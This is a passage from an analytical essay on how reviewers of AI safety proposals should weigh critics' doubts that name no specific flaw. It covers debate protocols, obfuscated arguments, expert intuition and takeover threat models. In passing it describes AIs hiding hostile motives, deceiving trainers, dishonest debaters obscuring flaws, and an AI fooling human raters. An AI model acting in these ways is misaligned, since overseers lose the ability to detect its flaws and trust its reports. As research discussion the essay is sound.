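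Security experts don't always wait for a proof of concept (POC). A commenter pointed out that cryptographers were holding a conference on defenses against quantum computers in 2006, when the best demonstration of the relevant attack had factored 15 into 3 and 5. Developers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, treat crashes that show signs of memory corruption as security flaws, because they presume someone could exploit some of them with enough effort. lc replied that Mozilla can do this because the security community has already turned tens of thousands of similar bugs into working attacks, while alignment researchers don't agree on what the real problems are. So the security norm allows doubts without an exploit, provided they are backed by a mechanism or a track record. A later commenter under lc's essay thought the norm couldn't be taken literally for future technologies, since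 nobody should want a proof of concept of a misaligned superintelligence, and suggested "POC || admit you're unsure", where "||" means "or".

### Doubts that nothing could refute

An unspecific doubt may also survive any evidence against it. *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* makes this complaint about several works on AI risk. It says they offer a list of possible routes to extinction rather than a single line of argument, so whenever someone closes off one route, another appears.

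The complaint is fair if ruling out routes to failure never makes the critic less worried. Suppose he puts the chance of failure at 50 percent, and builders then rule out routes that made up half of it. That leaves 25 points of failure and 50 of success, so his estimate should fall to 33 percent. He may then name a new route, but if he had already allowed for routes he hadn't thought of, he should take most of its probability from that allowance. A critic who adds each new route to the total and never subtracts the old ones will stay at 50 percent whatever the builders do.

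Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, make a broader version of this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They are responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI trained by anything like current methods would have alien preferences and would kill everyone while pursuing them. The founders want a theory supported by evidence, and they call a theory of deep learning "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems. They don't demand direct evidence of a hostile superintelligence, which they say would be unreasonable.

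Barnett and colleagues argue that existing AI doesn't behave as Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training data, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of bad behavior, such as a model that resorted to blackmail and another that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that this behavior is recognizably human, so it counts against alien motives. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is trying to poison the office. People share cookies for many reasons, and the suspicion is implausible without specific evidence of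 a plot.

Yudkowsky and Soares, however, offer much more than a bare doubt. They name a mechanism (training selects for behavior without determining the motives behind it), and one of the book's three parts is a story about an AI called Sable that defeats humanity. So a critic can provide a detailed failure story and still face the complaint that nobody can test his claims. A builder who would reject the story for this reason should ask for evidence instead of a story.

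The most useful replies explain why the evidence might be missing. One commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues said that arguments about future systems have to be partly logical, because some dangerous behavior may not appear, or may be easy to counter, until systems are very capable. If a person can work out how an AI might deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry that a more capable AI will do it, even if no current model can. When researchers produce such behavior in the lab, people tend to dismiss the experiment as artificial.

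S.K.'s *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* answers Mechanize Work's essay almost line by line. Some of the answers are weak, such as the one that cites a Theodore Dreiser novel against the claim that upbringing reliably shapes people's morals. But S.K. also points out that no known model could take over or survive without humans, so a model would gain nothing by trying. A model that wanted to take over and understood its position would behave much like one that had no such desire, so good behavior is only weak evidence that a model doesn't want to take over.

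This reply works best for models clever enough to wait. If training usually produced hostile motives, some less capable models should have had them too and failed to hide them, so their good behavior is some evidence that it doesn't. But the cookie comparison is weaker than it looks, because people trust the coworker after meeting thousands of others who didn't poison anyone, and nobody has that experience with superintelligent AI.

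A lack of formal proof may be equally uninformative. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) study the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, leads to human extinction. They take no position on whether the claim is true, but they think any model realistic enough to test it may be too complex to analyse. If so, current scientific methods might not detect the danger even if it is real.

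Another defender of Yudkowsky's position has argued that the problem applies to both sides. Imagine two people watching a dog in a burning house. Both expect the fire to grow, but one says it will kill the dog and the other says the dog will somehow be fine. They make the same predictions until the end, so neither can complain that the other's view is untestable. A critic answered that some theories are worse because they can never turn out to be wrong. A theory that the sky is green could be wrong, and so could a theory that it isn't, but a theory that allows for both could not.

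The claim that superintelligence would kill everyone could turn out to be wrong, but it is hard to check in practice because finding out that it was right would be a disaster. That doesn't make it false, but people should be suspicious of great confidence in a claim that nobody can check. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours however anyone trains it. A reviewer can object to this as she would to the developer who was 99.99999 percent sure, because things might go well in a way that nobody has described. Barnett and colleagues have a strong case against that degree of confidence, but not against taking the danger seriously.

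### A probability without predictions

An unspecific doubt amounts to a claim that the catch-all hypothesis, "something not on our list", has a substantial probability. Bayesian reasoning updates the probability of a hypothesis according to how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, but the catch-all doesn't determine that likelihood.

Suppose a reviewer gives a proposal a 60 percent chance of being sound, a 20 percent chance of having a flaw on her list, and a 20 percent chance of having some other flaw. She runs a test that a sound system would pass 95 percent of the time and a system with a listed flaw would pass 10 percent of the time. To update these probabilities if the system passes, she also needs to know how often a system with an unlisted flaw would pass.

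| Assumed chance of passing with an unlisted flaw | Sound after a pass | Listed flaw | Unlisted flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| 95% | 73% | 3% | 24% |

If unlisted flaws don't affect the test result, a pass raises the probability of the catch-all, which gains part of the probability that the listed flaws lose. Its probability relative to soundness stays at one to three. Tests designed around known failures will often be like this, so they can leave an unspecific doubt almost unchanged.

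Many philosophers conclude that the catch-all shouldn't have a probability. Chloé de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, traces the idea to Abner Shimony, who named the catch-all in 1970, and to Wesley Salmon, who wrote of its "utter intractability". They would calculate probabilities only within the possibilities under consideration. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, whose book *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) is about reasoning with unknown possibilities, develop a detailed version in which probabilities are relative to an "awareness context", roughly the possibilities a person is currently aware of. A reviewer who follows this approach can still compare two failures on her list. But her estimate that a proposal is safe then means "safe, if we have thought of everything", and a critic with an unspecific doubt is questioning whether we have.

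De Canson argues that people can know useful things about a possibility without knowing what it is. She imagines someone who has received a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. He has never heard of short stories. If he knows that his friend loves experimental literature, he has good reason to think the book is probably neither. Meanwhile, he may have no idea whether a novel is more likely than poems, although he knows what both are. So it can be hard to assign a probability to a hypothesis whether or not a person can describe it.

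This helps the critic, but it also asks something of him. The man with the book had a reason for his doubt, which was what he knew about his friend. A critic needs a similar reason, such as the record of comparable proposals, and if he has none his probability is as cheap as the doubt was. (Some critics have much stronger reasons and still can't say where the flaw is.)

Her account also shows what should happen when someone thinks of a new possibility, which philosophers call awareness growth. When the man learns about short stories, "something else" splits into "short stories" and "something else still". Suppose the reviewer hears a new failure story and decides that it accounts for 5 of the 20 percentage points she had given to unlisted flaws. Her probability for listed flaws rises from 20 to 25 percent and her probability for unlisted flaws falls from 20 to 15. The total chance of a flaw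 remains 40 percent, so hearing a failure she had already allowed for named shouldn't alarm her.

It could still change her mind in other ways. She may decide that there are more unlisted flaws than she thought if the critic found the story in ten minutes. The story might also make a failure she had already listed more plausible. For example, once someone suggests that the AI could bribe a technician, she may think it more likely that the AI could persuade an evaluator. Some philosophers hold that people shouldn't change their probabilities for propositions that the growth in awareness doesn't affect, a rule called reverse Bayesianism. Steele and Stefánsson reject it, and de Canson leaves the question open.

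### What the catch-all can still guide

Even a rough figure for the catch-all limits how confident a reviewer can be in a proposal. If she thinks there is at least a 10 percent chance of an unlisted flaw, she can't say that the proposal is more than 90 percent likely to be sound, however many listed failures the builder has fixed. She can also use the figure to decide how large a safety margin to ask for, if the proposal has a measurable risk that a margin could apply to.

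The catch-all can change which proposal she should choose, even though it adds the same probability of failure to both. Suppose a failure of proposal A would do 100 units of harm because nobody could stop it, while a failure of B would do 20 because the operators could switch the system off in time.

| | Chance of a listed failure | Expected harm from listed failures | Expected harm with a 20-point allowance for unlisted failures |
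|---|---|---|---|
| A, irreversible | 5% | 5 | 25 |
| B, reversible | 30% | 6 | 10 |

A is slightly better if she counts only the failures on her list, but B is much better once she allows for unlisted ones, because each of those does less damage under B. This partly answers the objection that a bare doubt can't rank proposals. The doubt can't change which proposal is more likely to fail, but it can be a reason to prefer the one whose failures people can survive. B loses this advantage if the unlisted failures include ways for the system to prevent the operators from switching it off.

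The pace of deployment raises the same issue. Barnett and colleagues argue that developers made cars, planes and language models safer by releasing successive versions, observing problems and fixing them. This is a good way to handle unimagined failures, since developers only have to recognize a failure when it happens, but it requires early failures to be visible and survivable. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI will at some point become powerful enough to kill everyone, and that a method tested only before that point has to work the first time after it. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a large continuum between harmless and all-powerful systems. They compare the middle of it to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't easily take over the world.

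The continuum gives developers more chances to notice a problem, but only if the problem is visible. S.K. cites *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which an intermediate AI is already misaligned and nobody notices, because researchers can't read its reasoning. So the disagreement is partly about whether small warnings will precede large unimagined failures. A reviewer with an unspecific doubt can reasonably approve gradual deployment, with pauses to look for problems, if those warnings will come. If they may not, going slowly protects less, and she needs more evidence before the irreversible step.

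She can also watch for signs that her whole list is wrong. Each hypothesis on it implies roughly how often its predictions should succeed, and if all of them keep doing worse than that, the truth is probably something else. Suppose she gives unlisted explanations only 5 percent, and then a model does something to which every hypothesis on her list gave a 1 percent chance. If she thinks that unlisted explanations together made such behavior 20 percent likely, their probability jumps to 51 percent:

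(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51

The 20 percent is a judgment, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on its exact value. At 10 percent the answer is still about 34. She wouldn't know what was wrong with the proposal, but she would have a reason to stop relying on her list and look for explanations that aren't on it.

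## When a critic can know that a flaw exists but not where

A reviewer can have good reason to think a proposal is flawed without knowing what the flaw is. Number theory has a cleaner example. If a number n is prime and larger than 2, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime. It must be a product of smaller numbers, but the calculation doesn't reveal which ones (7 and 13). Those are easy to find, but for some numbers with hundreds of digits, a computer can quickly show that factors exist even though no known method would find them in a reasonable time. It would be a mistake to call such a number prime because nobody can name its factors.

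A critic of a long argument can also know that it contains a flaw without knowing where. Researchers who study debates between AI systems have worked out what happens when a judge insists that the critic point to the flaw.

### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two systems take turns making short statements about a question or a plan, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The systems learn by playing this game against each other.

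*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI has written a large change to a program, and a second claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step and cites the documentation of a library the function uses. The second replies that the program runs on a different version of the library. The judge now only has to check which version the program runs on, without understanding the rest of the code.

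Debate works because the critic can lead the judge to the flaw. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power could use debate to get correct answers to problems much harder than it could solve alone. But they assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power and could therefore find every flaw, which real debaters can't.

### One false step in a hundred

Suppose a builder's argument has 100 steps, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow, and exactly one is false. The critic has strong independent evidence that the conclusion is false, but all 100 steps look equally plausible to him. If he has to name the false step or concede, he can only guess, and he will be right 1 percent of the time. The builder wins the other 99 percent of the time with a bad argument, so a builder who wants to win would learn to write arguments like this one.

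More rounds of debate make the error harder to find. If the builder defends the false step with another 100 steps, one of them false, a critic who guesses both times reaches the error once in 10,000 debates.

Barnes and Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020), after trying out debate with human debaters and judges. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying. He picks a claim related to the answer he has to defend, one that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. He argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way, and keeps going. He doesn't know which of his claims are false either, so questioning him won't reveal which ones are.

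A builder could do much the same thing without being dishonest, if he believes in his proposal and looks for whatever plausible claims would support it.

Barnes and Christiano also give a simplified example about RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. The honest debater argues that a test shows the number has factors, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. If he could reliably tell, both here and each time his opponent split a range into smaller ones, he could factor the number. Meanwhile, the dishonest debater can say that the proof of the test's reliability must contain a mistake, but that he doesn't know where.

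They don't think this example would fool a judge. The honest debater might convince her that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. Failing to find a mistake would then be evidence that the proof has none, whereas nobody would expect to find the factors in any case. A judge can tell the two arguments apart if she knows the detection rate for each. The problem is serious when she doesn't, which seems to have been the case with the physics questions.

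### Why the judge can't reject every suspect argument

The judge could instead reject any long argument if the critic insists that it contains an error somewhere. But a dishonest critic can say this about a sound argument, and the judge can hardly tell the two situations apart, because every step she checks in the sound argument will be correct, and so will 99 out of 100 steps in the flawed one.

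Suppose she thinks a 100-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step. If she checks ten steps at random and they are all correct, the probability of a false step falls from 50 percent to 47. To get it below 5 percent, she would have to check 95 of the 100 steps, so the debate would save her almost no work.

She also has to be extremely sure of each step. If she is 99 percent sure of each of 100 steps and her possible mistakes are independent, the probability that all the steps are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote, the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater, and they thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

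They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless there are many flaws. They also believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind. A reviewer who accepted only these two kinds of argument would therefore turn down some good proposals along with the bad ones.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

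Brown-Cohen and colleagues change what the critic has to do. In their protocol, an AI called the prover takes the builder's part, and another called the estimator takes the critic's. The estimator never has to point to a flaw. The debate goes like this:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
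3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including to combinations of them.
4. The prover chooses the subclaim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and the next round is about that subclaim.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges a simple claim directly.

In each round, the prover also says whether the estimator's current probability is too low or too high. In the last round, its payoff is

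s × (t − p)

where p is the estimator's probability, t is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 if not, and s is +1 if the prover said "too low" and −1 if it said "too high". In earlier rounds, the payoff works in the same way, except that t depends on what the estimator's new probabilities for the subclaims imply about the main claim. So the prover can also profit by catching the estimator in an inconsistency.

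In the 100-step example, the estimator can say that exactly one step is false and that each step is equally likely to be the false one. This makes the conclusion certainly false, while each individual step has a 99 percent chance of being true. The prover must now bet against one of those 99 percents. If it says "too low" about a step, it gains 0.01 when the step is true and loses 0.99 when it is false, so on average it gets

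0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

The prover also averages zero if it says "too high". It can gain only if it knows more than the estimator about where the flaw is. The estimator breaks even with no more knowledge than the critic who had to name the step and would have lost 99 times out of 100.

The general proof relies on a similar idea. For any strategy the prover might use, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't tell apart from the truth, on average over the questions. This estimator may run the prover's strategy many times to work out its probabilities. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so a real debate would have to split the 100 steps into small groups instead of putting them all in one round.

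With d levels of subclaims, a prover that answers everything correctly is guaranteed an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does, as long as its argument is stable. Here ρ measures how fragile the argument is. If a prover is right only a fraction a of the time, some estimator can hold its average payoff to about a/ρ^(d+1). The prover therefore does best by being right, but the difference can be tiny. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a prover that is always right gets at least 1/256 on average, and one that is right 80 percent of the time can be held to about 1/320, so training would need many debates.

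### Fragile arguments

An argument is stable if a small probability of error in each subclaim can't have a large effect on its conclusion. More precisely, suppose each subclaim has the wrong truth value with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, however the errors are correlated, its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

For example, suppose a claim is true if a majority of 99 papers support it. If 66 papers support it, 17 of them would have to be wrong to remove the majority, but if only 50 do, one wrong paper is enough.

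| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Minimum chance that a well-chosen random check finds an error, if the conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 of 66 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 of 50 | 50 | 2% |
| 100 steps must all be true | 1 of 100 | 100 | 1% |

The last column is 1/ρ. A critic of the 100-step argument again has a 1 percent chance of finding the flaw, because the argument is as fragile as an argument of that length can be.

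Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability only to protect honest provers. The protocol is cautious, in that it rejects a true claim if only fragile arguments support it. In a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post introducing the protocol, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She had always thought the difficulty was telling sound fragile arguments from unsound ones, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might hide a flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply, in effect, that people should be suspicious of any argument that fails if one of many imprecise human judgments is wrong. That seems reasonable for a claim that a drug works, but a mathematical proof also fails if one step is wrong, and people are right to trust many proofs.

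Their own earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later became co-authors found the error and fixed it by changing the definition.

The same three researchers and one of the original authors have since designed a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the critic has two options after the builder breaks a claim into subclaims. He can pick one subclaim for the next round, or he can show that the builder's argument is too sensitive to small errors and win at once. A builder who cites 50 papers out of 99 would lose this way, even if all 50 were correct. The critic can use the second option without knowing where the flaw is, or even whether there is one.

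If the argument isn't too sensitive, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he can calculate from the argument's structure. When the original claim is false, he catches the builder with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1 in 64, so 300 debates would expose a false claim about 99 percent of the time. If every claim rests on 99 papers, checking everything would mean judging 99³, or 970,299, claims.

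This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the earlier one held only on average. Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every protocol that treats human judgment as a black box. If the best available argument has fragility ρ at each step, any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ questions to have a reasonable chance of finding a false subclaim. Better rules therefore can't make it possible to check fragile arguments with few questions. That would require knowing more about how human judgments work, for instance that certain mistakes tend to occur together.

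It is unclear whether AI systems would learn to debate honestly under these rules. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to act as prover and estimator on multiple-choice questions about long passages, with larger models standing in for the human judge. They started with a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, which is tiny by current standards. They report that training didn't produce truthful or robust reasoning, and that the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. They attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what this kind of training can learn, not just to the models' size. But the untrained estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so the experiment is weak evidence about more capable systems. Li and colleagues expect their protocol to be easier to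 train, because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

A human reviewer can use some of this without running a formal debate. She can ask a critic who can't find the flaw to divide his doubt among the steps of the builder's argument. If he puts 40 percent of it on one step, she knows where to look first. The critic can also object that the argument is fragile. If it needs 12 independent assumptions to hold and the builder is 95 percent sure of each, the chance that they all hold is only 54 percent. The builder can respond by finding a second line of support for the weakest assumptions, even without knowing which one is false.

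The guarantees are harder to carry over because they assume that every debate ends with a claim a person can judge correctly. An argument about a future AI system may end with a claim about how very large networks generalize, which no judge can settle by looking.

### Noticing a flaw and explaining it

Even when a critic has noticed something real, he may be unable to explain it. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, developed a way of measuring this in language models. They compared three abilities, using how good a model's answers were as a common scale:

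- *Generation* is the average quality of the model's answers.
- *Discrimination* is the quality of the answer that ranks highest when the model writes several and scores them itself.
- *Critique* is the quality of the answer that ranks highest when the ranking depends on how serious a flaw the model's written critiques point out in each one.

If discrimination gives better answers than critique, the model can recognize bad answers that it can't show to be bad. Measurements on text summarization, the main task studied, suggested that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they can't or don't put into critiques.

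On three artificial tasks (addition, alphabetising words and a reading test), models did better at critique than at discrimination. But the comparison gave critique an advantage, because a human checked whether each critique was valid, while the discriminating model had to rely on its own judgment. Saunders and colleagues therefore describe another version in which a model rates how helpful the critiques are, and they expect the two versions to agree for very large models. The models they tested were much weaker than today's, so the size of any gap in 2022 is a poor guide to its size now. The method is still useful because it can show that a model has detected a flaw even if nobody can get the model to describe it.

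Human experts have the same difficulty. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90 percent confident far more often than they can write an argument that would justify it to a layperson. The expert may rely on concepts the layperson lacks, and trust them because of long experience.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of nurses in a newborn intensive care unit. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how they knew. The researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified a range of signs, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers used the signs to teach new nurses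 what to look for.

A doctor who ignored the nurses until they could name a sign would have lost valuable time. But the nurses' knowledge became much more useful once the researchers helped them put it into words by asking about particular babies. A reviewer could try the same with a critic who doubts a proposal but can't say where the flaw is. She could ask which earlier proposals gave him the same feeling, what went wrong with them, and what change to the present one would remove it.

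### When a doubt deserves trust

The nurses turned out to be right, but many confident experts are wrong. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein, who developed the premortem, studied experts whose intuition works well. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert and found that they mostly didn't. They conclude that skilled intuition requires two conditions:

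1. The situation contains reliable signs of what is going to happen, whether or not the expert can say what they are.
2. The expert has had enough practice to learn those signs, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses and firefighters often meet both conditions, but long-term political forecasters do not. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated specialists were no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also describe a clear consensus that expertise in decisions appears only under conditions that researchers can specify.

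An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is correct, because correct and incorrect intuitions feel the same. Kahneman and Klein advise looking instead at the conditions in which the expert learned. They add that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts and much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

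Alignment research probably gives its critics fractionated expertise too. A critic who thinks that an algorithm on paper is broken can often find out within days by looking for a failure story, as Christiano does. After hundreds of attempts, the critic may well become good at sensing which proposals will break. But he gets clear feedback only when somebody finds the story. If nobody does, he can't tell whether his doubt was mistaken or there is a flaw that nobody can imagine. He therefore learns to recognize flaws that people can eventually describe, rather than the unimagined ones in dispute here.

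Experiments on existing models also give fairly quick feedback, and critics can test their skill by predicting the results. Emergent misalignment surprised researchers who had plenty of experience with language models, so this kind of skill has limits even for current systems. Critics have had no feedback on systems far more capable than any that exist. Their doubts about such systems may still be right, but the reviewer can't treat them like the nurses' doubts.

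The feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who had intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his intuitions by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. Something milder could happen in alignment if people drop a proposal because a respected critic dislikes it. Nobody finds out whether it would have worked, but the critic may remember it as another flawed proposal he spotted.

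A reviewer doesn't have to rely on a critic's memory if she has a record of his doubts and of what happened to the proposals. Suppose three critics have each given an opinion on 40 proposals, 20 of which turned out to be flawed and 20 sound. All three now tell the reviewer they have doubts about a new proposal of the same kind, which she had thought was 50 percent likely to be flawed.

| Critic | Flawed proposals he doubted | Sound proposals he doubted | Factor by which his doubt raises the odds | Probability of a flaw after his doubt alone |
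|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 4 | 80% |
| Ben | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 1.2 | 55% |
| Carl | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 1 | 50% |

Ben doubted more of the flawed proposals than Ana did, but his doubt is much weaker evidence of a flaw because he also doubted most of the sound ones. The reviewer can use these numbers even if none of the three explains anything.

A short record can make a critic look more reliable than he is. If he has doubted both of the flawed proposals he reviewed and neither of the two sound ones, his next doubt would seem to prove that there is a flaw. A simple correction is to add one imaginary doubt and one imaginary approval to each group, so that he has doubted 3 of 4 flawed proposals and 1 of 4 sound ones. His next doubt then triples the odds of a flaw. Ana's factor of 4 applies only to proposals like the 40 in her record. If those were all training methods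 for current models, the reviewer has no good reason to use the same factor for a proposal about superintelligent systems, and a figure closer to 1 would be safer.

The reviewer should also account for Ana's failure to find the flaw. How much this matters depends on how likely she was to find a flaw if there was one. If the argument is short and that chance was 80 percent, her failure multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.2. Together with her doubt, this gives odds of 0.8 to 1, or a 44 percent chance of a flaw, slightly lower than before she said anything. If the argument has 100 steps and she had only a 1 percent chance of finding the false one, the probability stays at about 80 percent. Both calculations treat her doubt and her search as independent, given whether the proposal is flawed. So it is fair to tell her to name the flaw or withdraw her objection in the first case, but doing so in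 the second would discard good evidence.

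## Standards between a full scenario and a bare doubt

A critic like Ana, who doubts a proposal but can't find the flaw, may still know that the proposal depends on something questionable, or that several earlier proposals failed in a way this one does nothing to prevent. A reviewer who insists on failure stories will never hear these objections. At least five kinds of objection require more than a bare doubt but less than a story, and the least demanding is to question an assumption.

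### Doubtful assumptions

To meet this standard, a critic names something that must be true for the proposal to be safe and gives a reason to think it may be false, but doesn't have to describe what would happen if it were. For example, the camera proposal is safe only if people who watch a predicted video can tell whether the future it shows is good. A critic could object that stage magicians regularly fool attentive audiences.

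Abram Demski's version of the builder-critic game relies on objections like this. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he asks the builder for a positive argument that the proposal is safe, with as few assumptions as possible, all explicit and plausible. The critic then looks for gaps in the reasoning or counterexamples that make an assumption less plausible than the builder needs it to be.

These counterexamples describe failures that a plan hasn't ruled out, which the critic need not expect to happen. Demski says he could easily forgive a reader of the alignment literature for concluding that researchers are confident that AI systems trained with rewards will "wirehead", for instance by seizing control of their own reward signal. Researchers mean that rewards can't rule this out. If a builder's plan relied on wireheading, the critic would ask what happens if the system *doesn't* wirehead.

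The critic may even think his counterexample is unlikely, in which case the two sides have to discuss how unlikely it is. Suppose the builder assumes that at least one of several coins will land heads, and the critic suggests that they might all land tails. With 10 coins, the chance is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if failure would be a catastrophe. With billions of coins, the chance is small enough for the builder to ignore. Demski adds that one improbable counterexample can make it obvious that there are many more like it. If the critic could easily come up with 50, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance, the assumption would fail about 5 percent of the time.

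Demski expects objections to become more formal as the proposal does. While the builder's argument is a few sentences of English, the critic can be just as informal, so a reviewer shouldn't reject "people can be fooled" as too vague an objection to a one-page sketch. Once the builder has a detailed argument with error rates in it, she can ask the critic which error rate is wrong. A fiddly technical objection is a good sign for the proposal, because a critic who thought the whole plan was doomed should have shown that first, if he could. If he feels it is doomed but can find only technical faults, Demski thinks he should report those. They are useful if the feeling is wrong, and if it is right, he can at least rule out the builder's versions one at a time.

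This standard can catch failures nobody has imagined. If people can't judge a future from a video, the proposal has a problem even if nobody can think of how an AI would exploit that. But the standard misses assumptions nobody has noticed, and a careless version allows bare doubts again. Any safety argument can include the assumption "nothing else will go wrong", and doubting that without a specific reason is still a bare doubt.

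The builder can reply with evidence for the assumption, or with another argument that doesn't need it. Demski suggests counting how many assumptions could be false without the whole case for safety failing. Suppose there are three assumptions and three arguments, each of which uses a different two. If any one assumption is false, one argument still works. If each assumption has an independent 90 percent chance of being true, a single argument has an 81 percent chance of working, while the chance that at least one of the three works is 97 percent. Demski warns that it is easy to inflate the count by including unconvincing arguments.

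The commenter TurnTrout worried that people who play this game treat a doubtful assumption as if it were false. In TurnTrout's example, an AI gets a reward for approaching a diamond, and a critic points out that the AI might come to understand its training process and pursue the reward instead of the diamond. TurnTrout conjectured that a network fresh from its initial training on ordinary data won't yet model its training process in detail. The early rewards might then attach to its concept of a diamond, and the motive to pursue reward might never develop. Researchers could learn something about this by looking inside networks to see which concepts drive their decisions. A critic who instead concludes that simple reinforcement learning won't work rejects a promising approach over a question that research might settle. After a few rounds of this, builders are exploring only a small and contorted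 set of proposals.

Demski replied that testing an assumption is a good move for the builder. TurnTrout then agreed that the complaint was about how people tend to play the game, not about its rules. They still disagreed about how much such tests could show. Demski is reluctant to generalize from today's systems to highly capable ones, and compared doing so to judging the land beyond the next hill by looking only at this side.

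I think both of them are right, depending on what the reviewer is deciding. A serious doubt about one assumption can be enough to reject deploying a system tomorrow, but if she is deciding what to fund, the same doubt may be a reason to pay for the experiment.

### Mechanisms with a plausible ending

Under a more demanding standard, the critic must make a mechanism claim and argue that some way of completing the story exists, though he doesn't have to complete it himself. The difficulty is deciding how much he can leave out.

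A commenter under *My research methodology* showed how little detail a failure story might need. In the commenter's story, developers train a model to do some task but fail to consider some situation that could come up. The model learns a rule that works in every situation they considered but fails in that one. When that situation comes up in the real world, the model does something terrible. The commenter couldn't name the task, the situation or the rule. But there was surely some way to fill them in that fitted everything the commenter knew about the world, and that was Christiano's own test for a plausible story. Since nobody can consider every situation, a story like this would count against any proposal.

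Christiano answered that he basically starts from there, but then asks what about the rule and the situation makes the model kill people. He usually begins by describing a model that behaves well in training and kills people elsewhere. He then tries to refute the story, perhaps by showing that some other model would do even better in training or be easier to learn. If he fails, he adds detail until he is fairly convinced that someone could fill in the rest. Sometimes a general argument convinces him, such as that a big enough model could certainly compute some quantity the story needs. He can't specify everything, because the model might have a billion parameters, so he pushes for more detail a limited number of times and then admits that the story seems plausible enough.

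This excludes some empty stories. The commenter's template fits a spam filter, because the filter will surely misfile some strange email that its developers didn't consider. But nobody can say what would make the filter kill anyone. A critic of the camera proposal does have an answer, and can give it without specifying the AI's plan, because an AI that searches for high ratings and can predict them has what it needs to find a plan that fools people.

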